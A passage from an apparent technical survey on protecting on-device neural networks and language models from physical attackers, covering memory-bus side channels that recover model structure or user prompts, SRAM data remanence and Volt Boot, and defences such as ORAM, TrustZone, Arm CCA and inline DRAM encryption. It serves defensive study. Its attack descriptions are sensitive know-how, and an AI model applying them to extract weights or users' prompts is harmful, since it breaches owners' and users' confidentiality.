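According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack could also extract weights, but only if the accelerator left out zeros to save memory traffic and the attacker could choose the network's inputs. Leaving out zeros makes the amount of data depend on the values. Even then, Che and Wang report in *DNNCloak* (2022), the attack recovered each weight only relative to the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its sums. *NeuroPlug* (2024) explains that HuffDuff, another attack on accelerators that skip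 zeros, uses timing to work out the size of a layer's filters. Storing zeros like any other value avoids the leak but gives up the savings in memory traffic.

Graphics processors are harder to interpret than simple accelerators because their caches absorb some of the memory traffic and they may split one layer into ten or more separate programs. In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to recognise sequences of layers, much as speech recognition uses context to identify an unclear word. They measured the error rate as the number of layers that would have to be added, removed or changed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the real number of layers. On an NVIDIA K40, the error rate was 4.0% for the image network ResNet34, 6.8% for the deeper ResNet152 and 14.4% for a large NASNet, which has more complicated connections.

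DeepSniffer did not recover the exact dimensions of the layers or attempt to recover weights. The researchers used the graphics processor's own performance counters instead of probing the bus, so their results show only what someone could infer from a recording of bus traffic.

To test whether the structure was useful, they prepared adversarial images on substitute networks and tried them on ResNet18:

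| Structure of the substitute networks | Images that fooled ResNet18 as intended |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to ResNet | 14.6–25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Structures recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

An attacker who guessed the right family of networks would already do much better than one who guessed wrong, and many developers start from a public network whose structure is no secret. Leaked addresses do more harm to a company that has designed an unusual network and wants to keep the design secret.

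### When the addresses depend on the input

Memory access patterns become a privacy problem when a network skips work depending on its input. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) used these patterns to infer the output of image networks that skip unimportant calculations. The observer learns something about the user's picture even though every value is encrypted.

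The same thing can happen with language models. In many of them, only some of a layer's neurons are active for any given token, and some software saves time by not reading the weights of the inactive ones. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack on such a system, running on a server protected by Intel's TDX. By observing which weights the model used for just 100 neurons in its first layer, the attack reconstructed prompts and answers almost word for word. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match.

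Their attacker controlled the server's host software and already had the weights of the underlying model, so the attack threatens the user's conversation rather than the model. Jo and colleagues list probing the address bus as another way to observe access patterns, but did not test it.

Skipping weights can speed up a language model on a phone, where the memory bus limits how fast the model generates text. MGX could still encrypt such a model correctly, since its version numbers allow for skipped calculations. But the memory addresses would then vary with the input, and a phone maker would have to weigh the extra speed against that leak.

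The tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens before the model processes it, has a similar weakness. It looks up pieces of the text in tables, so the addresses it accesses closely follow the text. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, that used these addresses to rebuild prompts with over 90% similarity on a TDX server. That attack also relied on malicious host software, which could observe accesses to the processor's caches. Someone probing a phone's memory bus would miss every lookup served from a cache.

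### Disguising the traffic

The most thorough defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM). It keeps changing where data is stored and adds dummy accesses, so that any two sequences of requests of the same length look alike. According to the 2019 preprint of DeepSniffer, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, ORAM can increase memory traffic by up to a factor of ten. A tenfold increase would cut the limit in the Llama example from about 7.5 tokens per second to less than one.

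ORAM is more practical for a small part of the system, such as the tokenizer. In the TDXRay study, a straightforward version made the tokenizer 53 to 369 times slower, and a tuned version made it 19.3 times slower. Lee and colleagues avoided nearly all of the delay by keeping several shuffled copies of the tokenizer's tables and reshuffling some while others were in use. With prompts of realistic length, users of three of the four models they tested waited no longer for the first token of the answer. The method did not hide the length of the prompt.

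This works because the tables are small and never change. A phone with 16 GB of DRAM couldn't hold several copies of an 8 GB model, and activations change constantly. But a model that always reads its weights in the same order doesn't need ORAM to protect the user's prompt, because the addresses of the weights reveal nothing about it.

Defences with less overhead try to hide only the network's structure. Randomly changing the apparent traffic volume by up to 30% raised DeepSniffer's error rate from 8% to 16%, so it still identified most layers correctly. Shuffling addresses does not hide that one layer reads what the previous one wrote. NeurObfuscator, a software tool, changes the network's structure without changing what it computes. Che and Wang object that the disguised network is then just as worth copying. This is a good objection if the aim is to prevent copying, but the tool may still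 help a company that wants to hide its original design.

Che and Wang's design, DNNCloak, splits layers into smaller ones, keeps some activations on the chip and adds dummy accesses. When it split each AlexNet layer into 32 parts on average, the number of possible structures rose from 24 to about 13 trillion. An attacker might not have to try them all, though, and DNNCloak has no general security proof like ORAM's.

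In simulations of four image networks, DNNCloak's disguise increased the time spent on memory access by 26%. The paper's headline figure is a 14% reduction, but this includes the time saved by removing the smallest 40% of the weights. A developer could also do that to an unprotected network, so 26% is the fairer figure. DNNCloak also saves time by encrypting only about a tenth of the weight data and shuffling the rest within each filter. The shuffled values remain readable in DRAM, so this protects the weights less than full encryption would.

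### How long SRAM keeps its contents

An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of transistors that holds its state while it has power. Without power, it usually loses the bit much faster than DRAM does, but the time varies widely. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tested eight standalone SRAM chips made between 1987 and 2000. At 24 °C, they kept their data for between 12 milliseconds and 3.5 seconds with the power pin grounded, and for up to 13 seconds with it disconnected. Chips that used less power kept their data longer.

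Skorobogatov found that several SRAM chips kept data for dangerously long after losing power, even at temperatures above −20 °C. Security engineers had believed that SRAM was safe above that temperature, and some devices erased their secrets if they got colder. Skorobogatov also calculated how much decay makes a 128-bit key safe. If 10% of the bits are wrong, an attacker must try about 2⁵⁸ keys, which 10,000 fast computers could do in hours. If 20% are wrong, the number is about 2⁸⁸, which is far too many to try.

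In the more recent *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues stored a picture in the SRAM built into a Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontroller. At room temperature, the picture began to degrade after 14 milliseconds without power and was gone after 45. At −25 °C, it was almost intact after 600 milliseconds. They also compared three standalone SRAM chips and found that those with smaller transistors lost their data sooner.

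Cooling did not preserve the cache contents of the larger processor on a Raspberry Pi 4. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks cooled the board to as low as −40 °C and cut its power for a few milliseconds. Afterwards, about half the bits in the cache were wrong, the same as chance. An ordinary cold-boot attack is therefore a poor way to read the SRAM in a processor like this one.

### Volt Boot

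Mahmod and Hicks found another way to preserve the data, which they called Volt Boot and first published in 2022. A system-on-chip has separate power supplies for different parts, partly to save energy. The researchers kept the part containing the SRAM powered from outside while the rest of the chip lost power and restarted. Since the memory never lost power, neither temperature nor retention time mattered. They tested three boards:

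| Board | Memory | What survived the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | First-level caches and vector registers | Everything |
| Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | Second-level cache | Nothing, because start-up code overwrote it |
| NXP i.MX53 | 128 KB of general on-chip SRAM | About 95%; start-up code overwrote the rest |

These results came from simple test programs that ran without an operating system. With Linux running on the Raspberry Pi 4, the researchers recovered practically all of a test array up to half the size of a 32 KB cache, and 86 to 92% of an array as large as the cache, because other programs had displaced some of it. Locking data in the cache, as Sentry does to keep it out of DRAM, would prevent this displacement and let an attacker recover all of the data.

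The attack contradicts the assumption that on-chip memory can't be read without opening the chip. However, a snapshot of this memory contains only a tiny part of a neural network. A 32 KB cache holds about one part in 250,000 of the 8 GB Llama weights. Leaking keys is more serious because they are small enough to fit completely and can decrypt much more data. A designer can limit the damage by keeping the long-term key to the model file in dedicated hardware and using a temporary key for DRAM.

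Mahmod and Hicks did not test a phone or a neural network. They used boards on which they could start software of their choice, and excluded devices permanently locked against new software. Communications of the ACM reprinted the paper in August 2025 with a commentary predicting "a significant impact in practice". The impact on phones depends on whether an attacker can get past the manufacturer's start-up checks, as with cold-boot attacks on stacked DRAM.

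### Protecting on-chip memory

Erasing SRAM during shutdown does not stop Volt Boot, because a sudden power cut prevents the erasure. The chip must instead clear the memory at startup, before any other software can read it. The firmware on Sentry's test tablet did this after a loss of power, but Mahmod and Hicks found that automatic hardware clearing was uncommon. Some processors can reset their second-level cache this way but not their first-level cache.

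One reason is that clearing a large memory line by line slows down start-up. The delay need not be serious for an NPU. The Snapdragon NPU can fill its 8 MB of memory from DRAM at 40 GB per second, and overwriting all of it at that rate would take about 0.2 milliseconds. Clearing might be slower early in start-up, before the chip reaches full speed, but a dedicated circuit could do it without waiting for software.

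Authenticated boot makes the processor refuse software without the manufacturer's signature, which blocks an attacker's program from running and reading the memory. Many phones already have it, but some simpler devices don't because it complicates updates. A bug in the start-up code can also defeat this protection, as the 2024 Pixel flaw showed.

TrustZone is more useful for SRAM than for DRAM, because Volt Boot reads SRAM through the processor, which can enforce the access controls. According to Mahmod and Hicks, removing the secure marking from memory erases its contents. CryptMe, which reserves its SRAM for the secure world, would therefore be better protected than Sentry if the hardware enforces this across a restart.

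TrustZone does not fully protect data in on-chip SRAM, however. SRAM cells change slightly depending on the data they hold over long periods, and *UnTrustZone* sped up this ageing to recover an AES key and firmware that TrustZone protected. Memory that holds the same key for years is probably more exposed to this attack than buffers that receive a new tile of weights every fraction of a millisecond.

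Changing the power design would address Volt Boot more directly. Chip makers are unlikely to give up separate power supplies, which they need for speed and energy efficiency, but they could make the chip briefly cut power to its own SRAM at every reset. This requires new hardware, so it can only help future chips.

### Power and electromagnetic measurements

Most designs that encrypt DRAM do not try to stop attackers who measure a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, though the MIT chip from 2024 does. Encrypting memory cannot prevent these leaks, because they come from the chip's calculations on plaintext. The survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) therefore separates attackers who can reach only the DRAM and the bus from those who attack the chip itself. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used electromagnetic and timing measurements to reverse-engineer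 neural networks. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) concerns attempts to find out whether particular data was used in training.

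## What devices on sale protect, and the problem of large language models

Some phones on sale encrypt part of their DRAM. iPhones have done so since at least 2014, and since 2020 the encryption has covered data that the phone's ordinary NPU uses to recognise faces. But the encrypted region is reserved for small secrets. A large language model takes up several gigabytes, and the phone reads nearly all of them for every token the model generates.

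### Apple's encrypted memory for face data

The Secure Enclave is a small, separate computer inside Apple's systems-on-chip, with its own processor and operating system. It protects storage keys and face data even from malware that has taken over the main processor's kernel. The Enclave works from a dedicated region of the device's DRAM, and Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how a circuit called the Memory Protection Engine guards that region:

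- Each time the device starts, the Enclave creates a random key, so the engine cannot decrypt anything left over from before.
- When the Enclave writes a block, the engine encrypts it with AES in XEX mode, on which AES-XTS is based, and stores a MAC with it.
- When the Enclave reads the block, the engine checks the MAC. If the MAC is wrong, the Enclave refuses all requests until the device restarts.
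- Since the A11 chip of 2017, each block has also had an anti-replay value, which serves as a version number. An integrity tree protects these values, and its root is in SRAM inside the Enclave.

Intel's original SGX had much the same protections, which Intel dropped when it extended encryption to all of a server's memory. Apple still uses them, but only for this one region.

Apple says that the anti-replay value goes into the MAC, but does not say whether the encryption also uses it. If not, the encryption is probably deterministic, like that on Intel's and AMD's servers.

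Apple calls its NPU the Neural Engine. On phones with Face ID, a part called the Secure Neural Engine turns pictures and depth measurements into a mathematical representation of the user's face. In the A11 to A13 chips, it belonged to the Enclave. Since the A14, it has been a secure mode of the Neural Engine that serves the main processor. A hardware controller switches the Neural Engine between secure tasks and tasks for the main processor, and resets it each time. In secure mode, the Neural Engine can use only its own range of memory, which has a separate encryption key.

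Apple has therefore shown that a phone's NPU can work with encrypted DRAM and still handle ordinary tasks. The company says the protection does not reduce performance, but it gives no throughput figures. Occasional face recognition also requires far less throughput than generating text. Apple mentions only biometric data as a use for the secure mode. It also says that the Enclave can treat its memory like "regular unencrypted DRAM", which suggests that the rest of the DRAM, where an app's model would be, is not encrypted.

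Face data is much easier to protect than a large model. It is small, only the Enclave needs it, and the phone's user wants it kept secret. It also differs from phone to phone, so an attacker who extracts it from one device learns nothing about other people's faces. A commercial model has the same weights on every phone, so an attacker needs to extract them only once.

### A microcontroller that decrypts weights as it reads them

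The STM32N6, a microcontroller with an NPU, protects the model but not the user's data. Its NPU decrypts weights while fetching them from external memory, which adds only three or four clock cycles of delay, according to STMicroelectronics. The decrypted weights normally stay inside the NPU. A trusted program has to load the key before the network runs, and the company leaves key management to the developer.

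The NPU cannot encrypt activations in the same way, but a small network may not need this. STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* describes an example network that recognises handwritten digits. Its 20 KB of weights are in external flash, and its 4 KB of activations are in on-chip memory. The NPU has four 448 KB blocks of this memory. A larger network might also need the example board's 32 MB of external RAM, where its activations would be readable.

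Layers that run in software leave another gap. The general-purpose core cannot decrypt weights, so the NPU has to decrypt them into a region of memory meant for activations. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret must make sure that this region is on the chip.

STMicroelectronics does not name the cipher the STM32N6 uses, and it advises developers to keep every setting except the address as secret as possible, because leaking one could make an attack easier. By contrast, a good standard cipher such as AES remains secure when everything but the key is public. The advice is also hard to follow, because the company's current software uses fixed, published values for every setting except the key. The company also describes no integrity check. The STM32N6 shows that decrypting weights on the fly can be fast, but a developer with a valuable model should ask for an independent analysis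 of the cipher.

### What Qualcomm, Google and Samsung document

The "inline crypto engine" in Qualcomm's phone chips encrypts files in storage, as Qualcomm's *Cryptography* explains. Qualcomm (2022) gives the same purpose for the version in the Snapdragon 845, 855 and 865. An engine like this decrypts a model file on its way into DRAM, so it does not protect the loaded model.

Google's storage encryption and the model encryption in Samsung's Knox do not protect a loaded model either. Android's pKVM software isolates protected virtual machines from the rest of the system. Moon and colleagues, who built their system ASGARD on pKVM, note that this isolation does not hold against someone with physical access to the hardware.

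Neither Google nor Samsung appears to claim that its phones encrypt their main memory. The phones could still do so, but a model's owner cannot rely on protection that the manufacturer has not promised.

### Arm's rules for encrypted memory

Arm designs the processor architecture that nearly all phones use, and its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) could make encrypted DRAM more common. CCA adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The realm world runs protected virtual machines, called realms, and the root world contains the security monitor. A realm can receive memory one page at a time, up to the device's total, so it avoids the small fixed regions that make TrustZone awkward for large models.

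CCA relies on a hardware feature called the Realm Management Extension (RME). Arm's specification for RME (Arm, 2021), last revised in December 2025, requires chips with this feature to encrypt all DRAM that belongs to the secure, realm or root world, with a different key or tweak for each world. The encryption must also depend on the address of each block, and a block may be as small as 16 bytes.

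If the chip has no integrity checks, changing one bit of ciphertext must scramble the whole block. This rules out plain counter mode. The chip also has to replace its keys when it restarts, which defeats a cold-boot attack.

Other protections are optional. A chip can have a separate encryption key for each realm, and manufacturers decide whether to protect integrity and freshness based on which attackers they want to stop. In slides on the threat model for realms, Arm (2022) lists physical probing and replay of DRAM among the attacks that require additional hardware. A device could therefore follow the rules for realms and still accept old data that an attacker had put back.

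The rules require encryption for TrustZone's secure world but not for the normal world, where Android and its apps run. A developer would have to move a model from the normal world into a protected one to benefit from the requirement. A system that already runs its model in the secure world would get encrypted DRAM on a chip with RME without being redesigned.

An NPU can read a realm's memory only if the chip also supports device assignment, a feature that lets a realm take control of a peripheral. The NPU doesn't need this feature to read the secure world's memory.

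RME is an optional part of Arm's architecture, so the version number of a phone's processor does not show whether the phone has it. Lumex, Arm's platform for flagship phones and PCs, has Armv9.3 cores, but a chip maker can build such cores without RME. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no mobile devices yet had hardware for confidential virtual machines such as realms.

### Three protected models, and the attacker they leave out

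Researchers have run models in TrustZone's secure world, in a pKVM virtual machine and in a realm. None of these systems shows that a model is safe from someone who reads the DRAM:

| System | Where the model runs | Models tested | Test hardware | Physical attacks on DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM (2026) | TrustZone's secure world | Language models of 1 to 8 GB | Single-board computer | Excluded |
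| ASGARD (2025) | pKVM virtual machine | Small image and text networks | Board with a Rockchip processor | Not covered |
| GuaranTEE (2024) | Arm CCA realm | A 16 MB image classifier | Simulator | Not discussed |

ASGARD gives the virtual machine direct control of the NPU. Six networks ran between 1.4% faster and 6.1% slower than without protection. Moon and colleagues write that ASGARD could also run on CCA, which would protect the model from physical memory probing because CCA encrypts the realm's memory. They had no CCA hardware to test this.

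Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *GUARANTEE* and used Arm's simulator. Running the classifier in a realm took about 63% more processor instructions per picture than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator counts instructions accurately but does not measure time accurately, so the experiment could not have measured how much encrypting memory slows the classifier. Siby and colleagues do not discuss memory encryption, although a real chip with realms would need it. They also left pictures and results in the normal world, where other software could read them.

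### How TZ-LLM starts a language model

TZ-LLM is the only one of the three systems whose designers tested it with models as large as Llama-3-8B. To see what they had to improve, Wang and colleagues measured a simple approach that loads the model into the secure world for each request and runs it on the general-purpose cores. With a prompt of 512 tokens, it took this long:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
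| Starting the software and preparing the tokenizer | 2.31 |
| Making room for the KV cache and activations | 0.17 |
| Making room for the weights | 4.18 |
| Reading the weights from storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypting the weights | 0.89 |
| Processing the prompt | 164.56 |

Making room takes so long because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions of memory. The operating system has to move other apps' data out of the way first. A permanently reserved region would avoid the delay, but it would take half the memory of a 16 GB phone.

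A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM prepares the weights in stages. While the processor computes with one layer, TZ-LLM makes room for later ones, loads their encrypted weights and decrypts them. It loads each piece into ordinary memory, then adds that memory to the secure region before decrypting the weights, so software in the normal world can never read the decrypted weights.

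The general-purpose cores free memory, decrypt weights and do some of the network's calculations, so these jobs compete for processor time. TZ-LLM gives priority to any calculation that is ready to run, and otherwise prepares the weights that the model will need soonest. It also divides the preparation into small pieces that it can interrupt. In the tests, the wait for the first token was at most 10.4% longer than the theoretical minimum for any such schedule.

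The NPU was harder to bring into the secure world because other apps need it. Its normal driver is part of a code base of about 60,000 lines, which is a lot of code to trust with the model. Switching the NPU between two full drivers would also take 32 ms each time. TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management to the normal driver and adds a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts and finishes the model's jobs. Before giving the NPU access to secure memory, the secure driver blocks the normal world from controlling the NPU and waits for any earlier job to end.

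With three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM shortened the average wait for the first token by 76.1 to 90.9% compared with the simple approach. Most of the gain came from the NPU, which alone reduced the wait by up to 87.2% in tests with fixed prompt lengths. Overlapping the stages then cut the remaining wait by up to 40.6%.

Comparing TZ-LLM with an unprotected system that also overlaps loading and computing better shows how much the protection slows it down. TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3% longer than that system to produce the first token and then generated text 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly.

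These overheads are low partly because TZ-LLM decrypts the weights only once per request, then leaves them in DRAM as plaintext while the model generates its answer. If there is enough memory, it also keeps the decrypted weights of the first layers after the answer is finished, so that the next one can start sooner. The plaintext weights are safe from the software attackers that Wang and colleagues consider, but someone who copies the DRAM could find part of the model there even when the model is idle.

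### Decrypting the weights for every token

To keep the weights encrypted in DRAM, a phone has to decrypt them each time they enter the chip. TZ-LLM's software decrypted 8,137 MB in 891.9 milliseconds, or about 9.1 GB per second. This delay would be tolerable while the model processes a prompt, because a single pass through the weights can serve all 512 tokens. But when the model generates text, each token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass, so Llama-3-8B could generate at most 1.1 tokens per second, even if everything except decryption took no time.

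The decryption rate D that a model needs is the amount of weight data it reads per token, W, multiplied by the number of tokens per second, r:

D = W × r

This gives the following limits for the four models in the TZ-LLM tests, with 8 bits per weight. The 60 GB per second is the DRAM bandwidth from the earlier Llama example.

| Model | Weights | Most tokens per second, decrypting at 9.1 GB/s | Most tokens per second, decrypting at 60 GB/s | Rate needed for 10 tokens per second |
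|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.0 GB | 9.1 | 60 | 10 GB/s |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3 GB | 2.8 | 18 | 33 GB/s |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 3.7 GB | 2.5 | 16 | 37 GB/s |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 GB | 1.1 | 7.4 | 81 GB/s |

Small networks do not have this problem. At 9.1 GB per second, software could decrypt the 16 MB classifier from GuaranTEE in less than 2 milliseconds, so a phone could decrypt it again for every picture. Systems such as GuardiaNN and Spitz, which decrypt weights in on-chip memory, also used networks small enough for modest AES hardware.

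Developers can halve W by storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8. A mixture-of-experts model reduces W further because it uses only some of its weights for each token, but the memory addresses it accesses then depend on the text.

Long conversations further increase the required decryption rate, because the model also reads its KV cache for each new token. The cache of Qwen3-1.7B grows by 56 KB per token. After 1,024 tokens, it adds only about 3% to the weights, which would take up roughly 1.7 GB at 8 bits each. After 32,000 tokens, the cache is about 1.8 GB, so the phone would have to decrypt about twice as much for each new token as it would for the weights alone. It would also have to encrypt each new cache entry before storing it.

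### What a hardware engine would have to deliver

A phone could avoid the limits of software with an inline engine, which is encryption hardware between the processor and the DRAM. The engine must handle data as fast as the memory supplies it, or it will slow the model down. That means about 60 GB per second in the Llama example, and about 85 GB per second on a phone with a 64-bit memory bus and fast LPDDR5X memory.

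A fast AES circuit can accept a new 16-byte block every clock cycle. At one billion cycles per second, it processes 16 GB per second, so a phone would need four circuits for 60 GB per second and six for 85 GB per second. Power is a bigger concern than the number of circuits. The earlier estimate of 1.9 watts at 60 GB per second assumed an older manufacturing process. On the same assumption, 85 GB per second would take about 2.7 watts.

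Chip makers can already buy a suitable AES-XTS engine from Synopsys, designed for the memory controllers of phones and other devices. The widest version handles 64 bytes at a time, so at 1 GHz it would process 64 GB per second if it accepts new data in every cycle. Synopsys says the engine adds as little as two cycles of delay. This is the vendor's best case, but a longer delay would matter little for weights that the phone can request early. The engine also supports up to 1,024 keys for different regions of memory, so a phone maker could give a model its own key.

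The NPU must be able to read the model through the engine, but ordinary apps must not be able to use the NPU to read the decrypted weights. Apple's secure mode solves this for face data, and TZ-LLM's small driver solves it in software for a language model. TrustZone and the engine could work together, with TrustZone controlling access to the memory and the engine protecting it from anyone who bypasses TrustZone. Encryption alone would be enough against someone who only copies the DRAM.

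No phone on sale is known to have an engine that encrypts its main memory. Apple's engine comes closest, but the company documents it only for the Secure Enclave and the data shared with the Secure Neural Engine. Chip makers can buy an engine from Synopsys, but that isn't evidence that any phone contains one. Outsiders would struggle to detect an undocumented engine, because they would have to read the phone's DRAM without using the processor that decrypts it.
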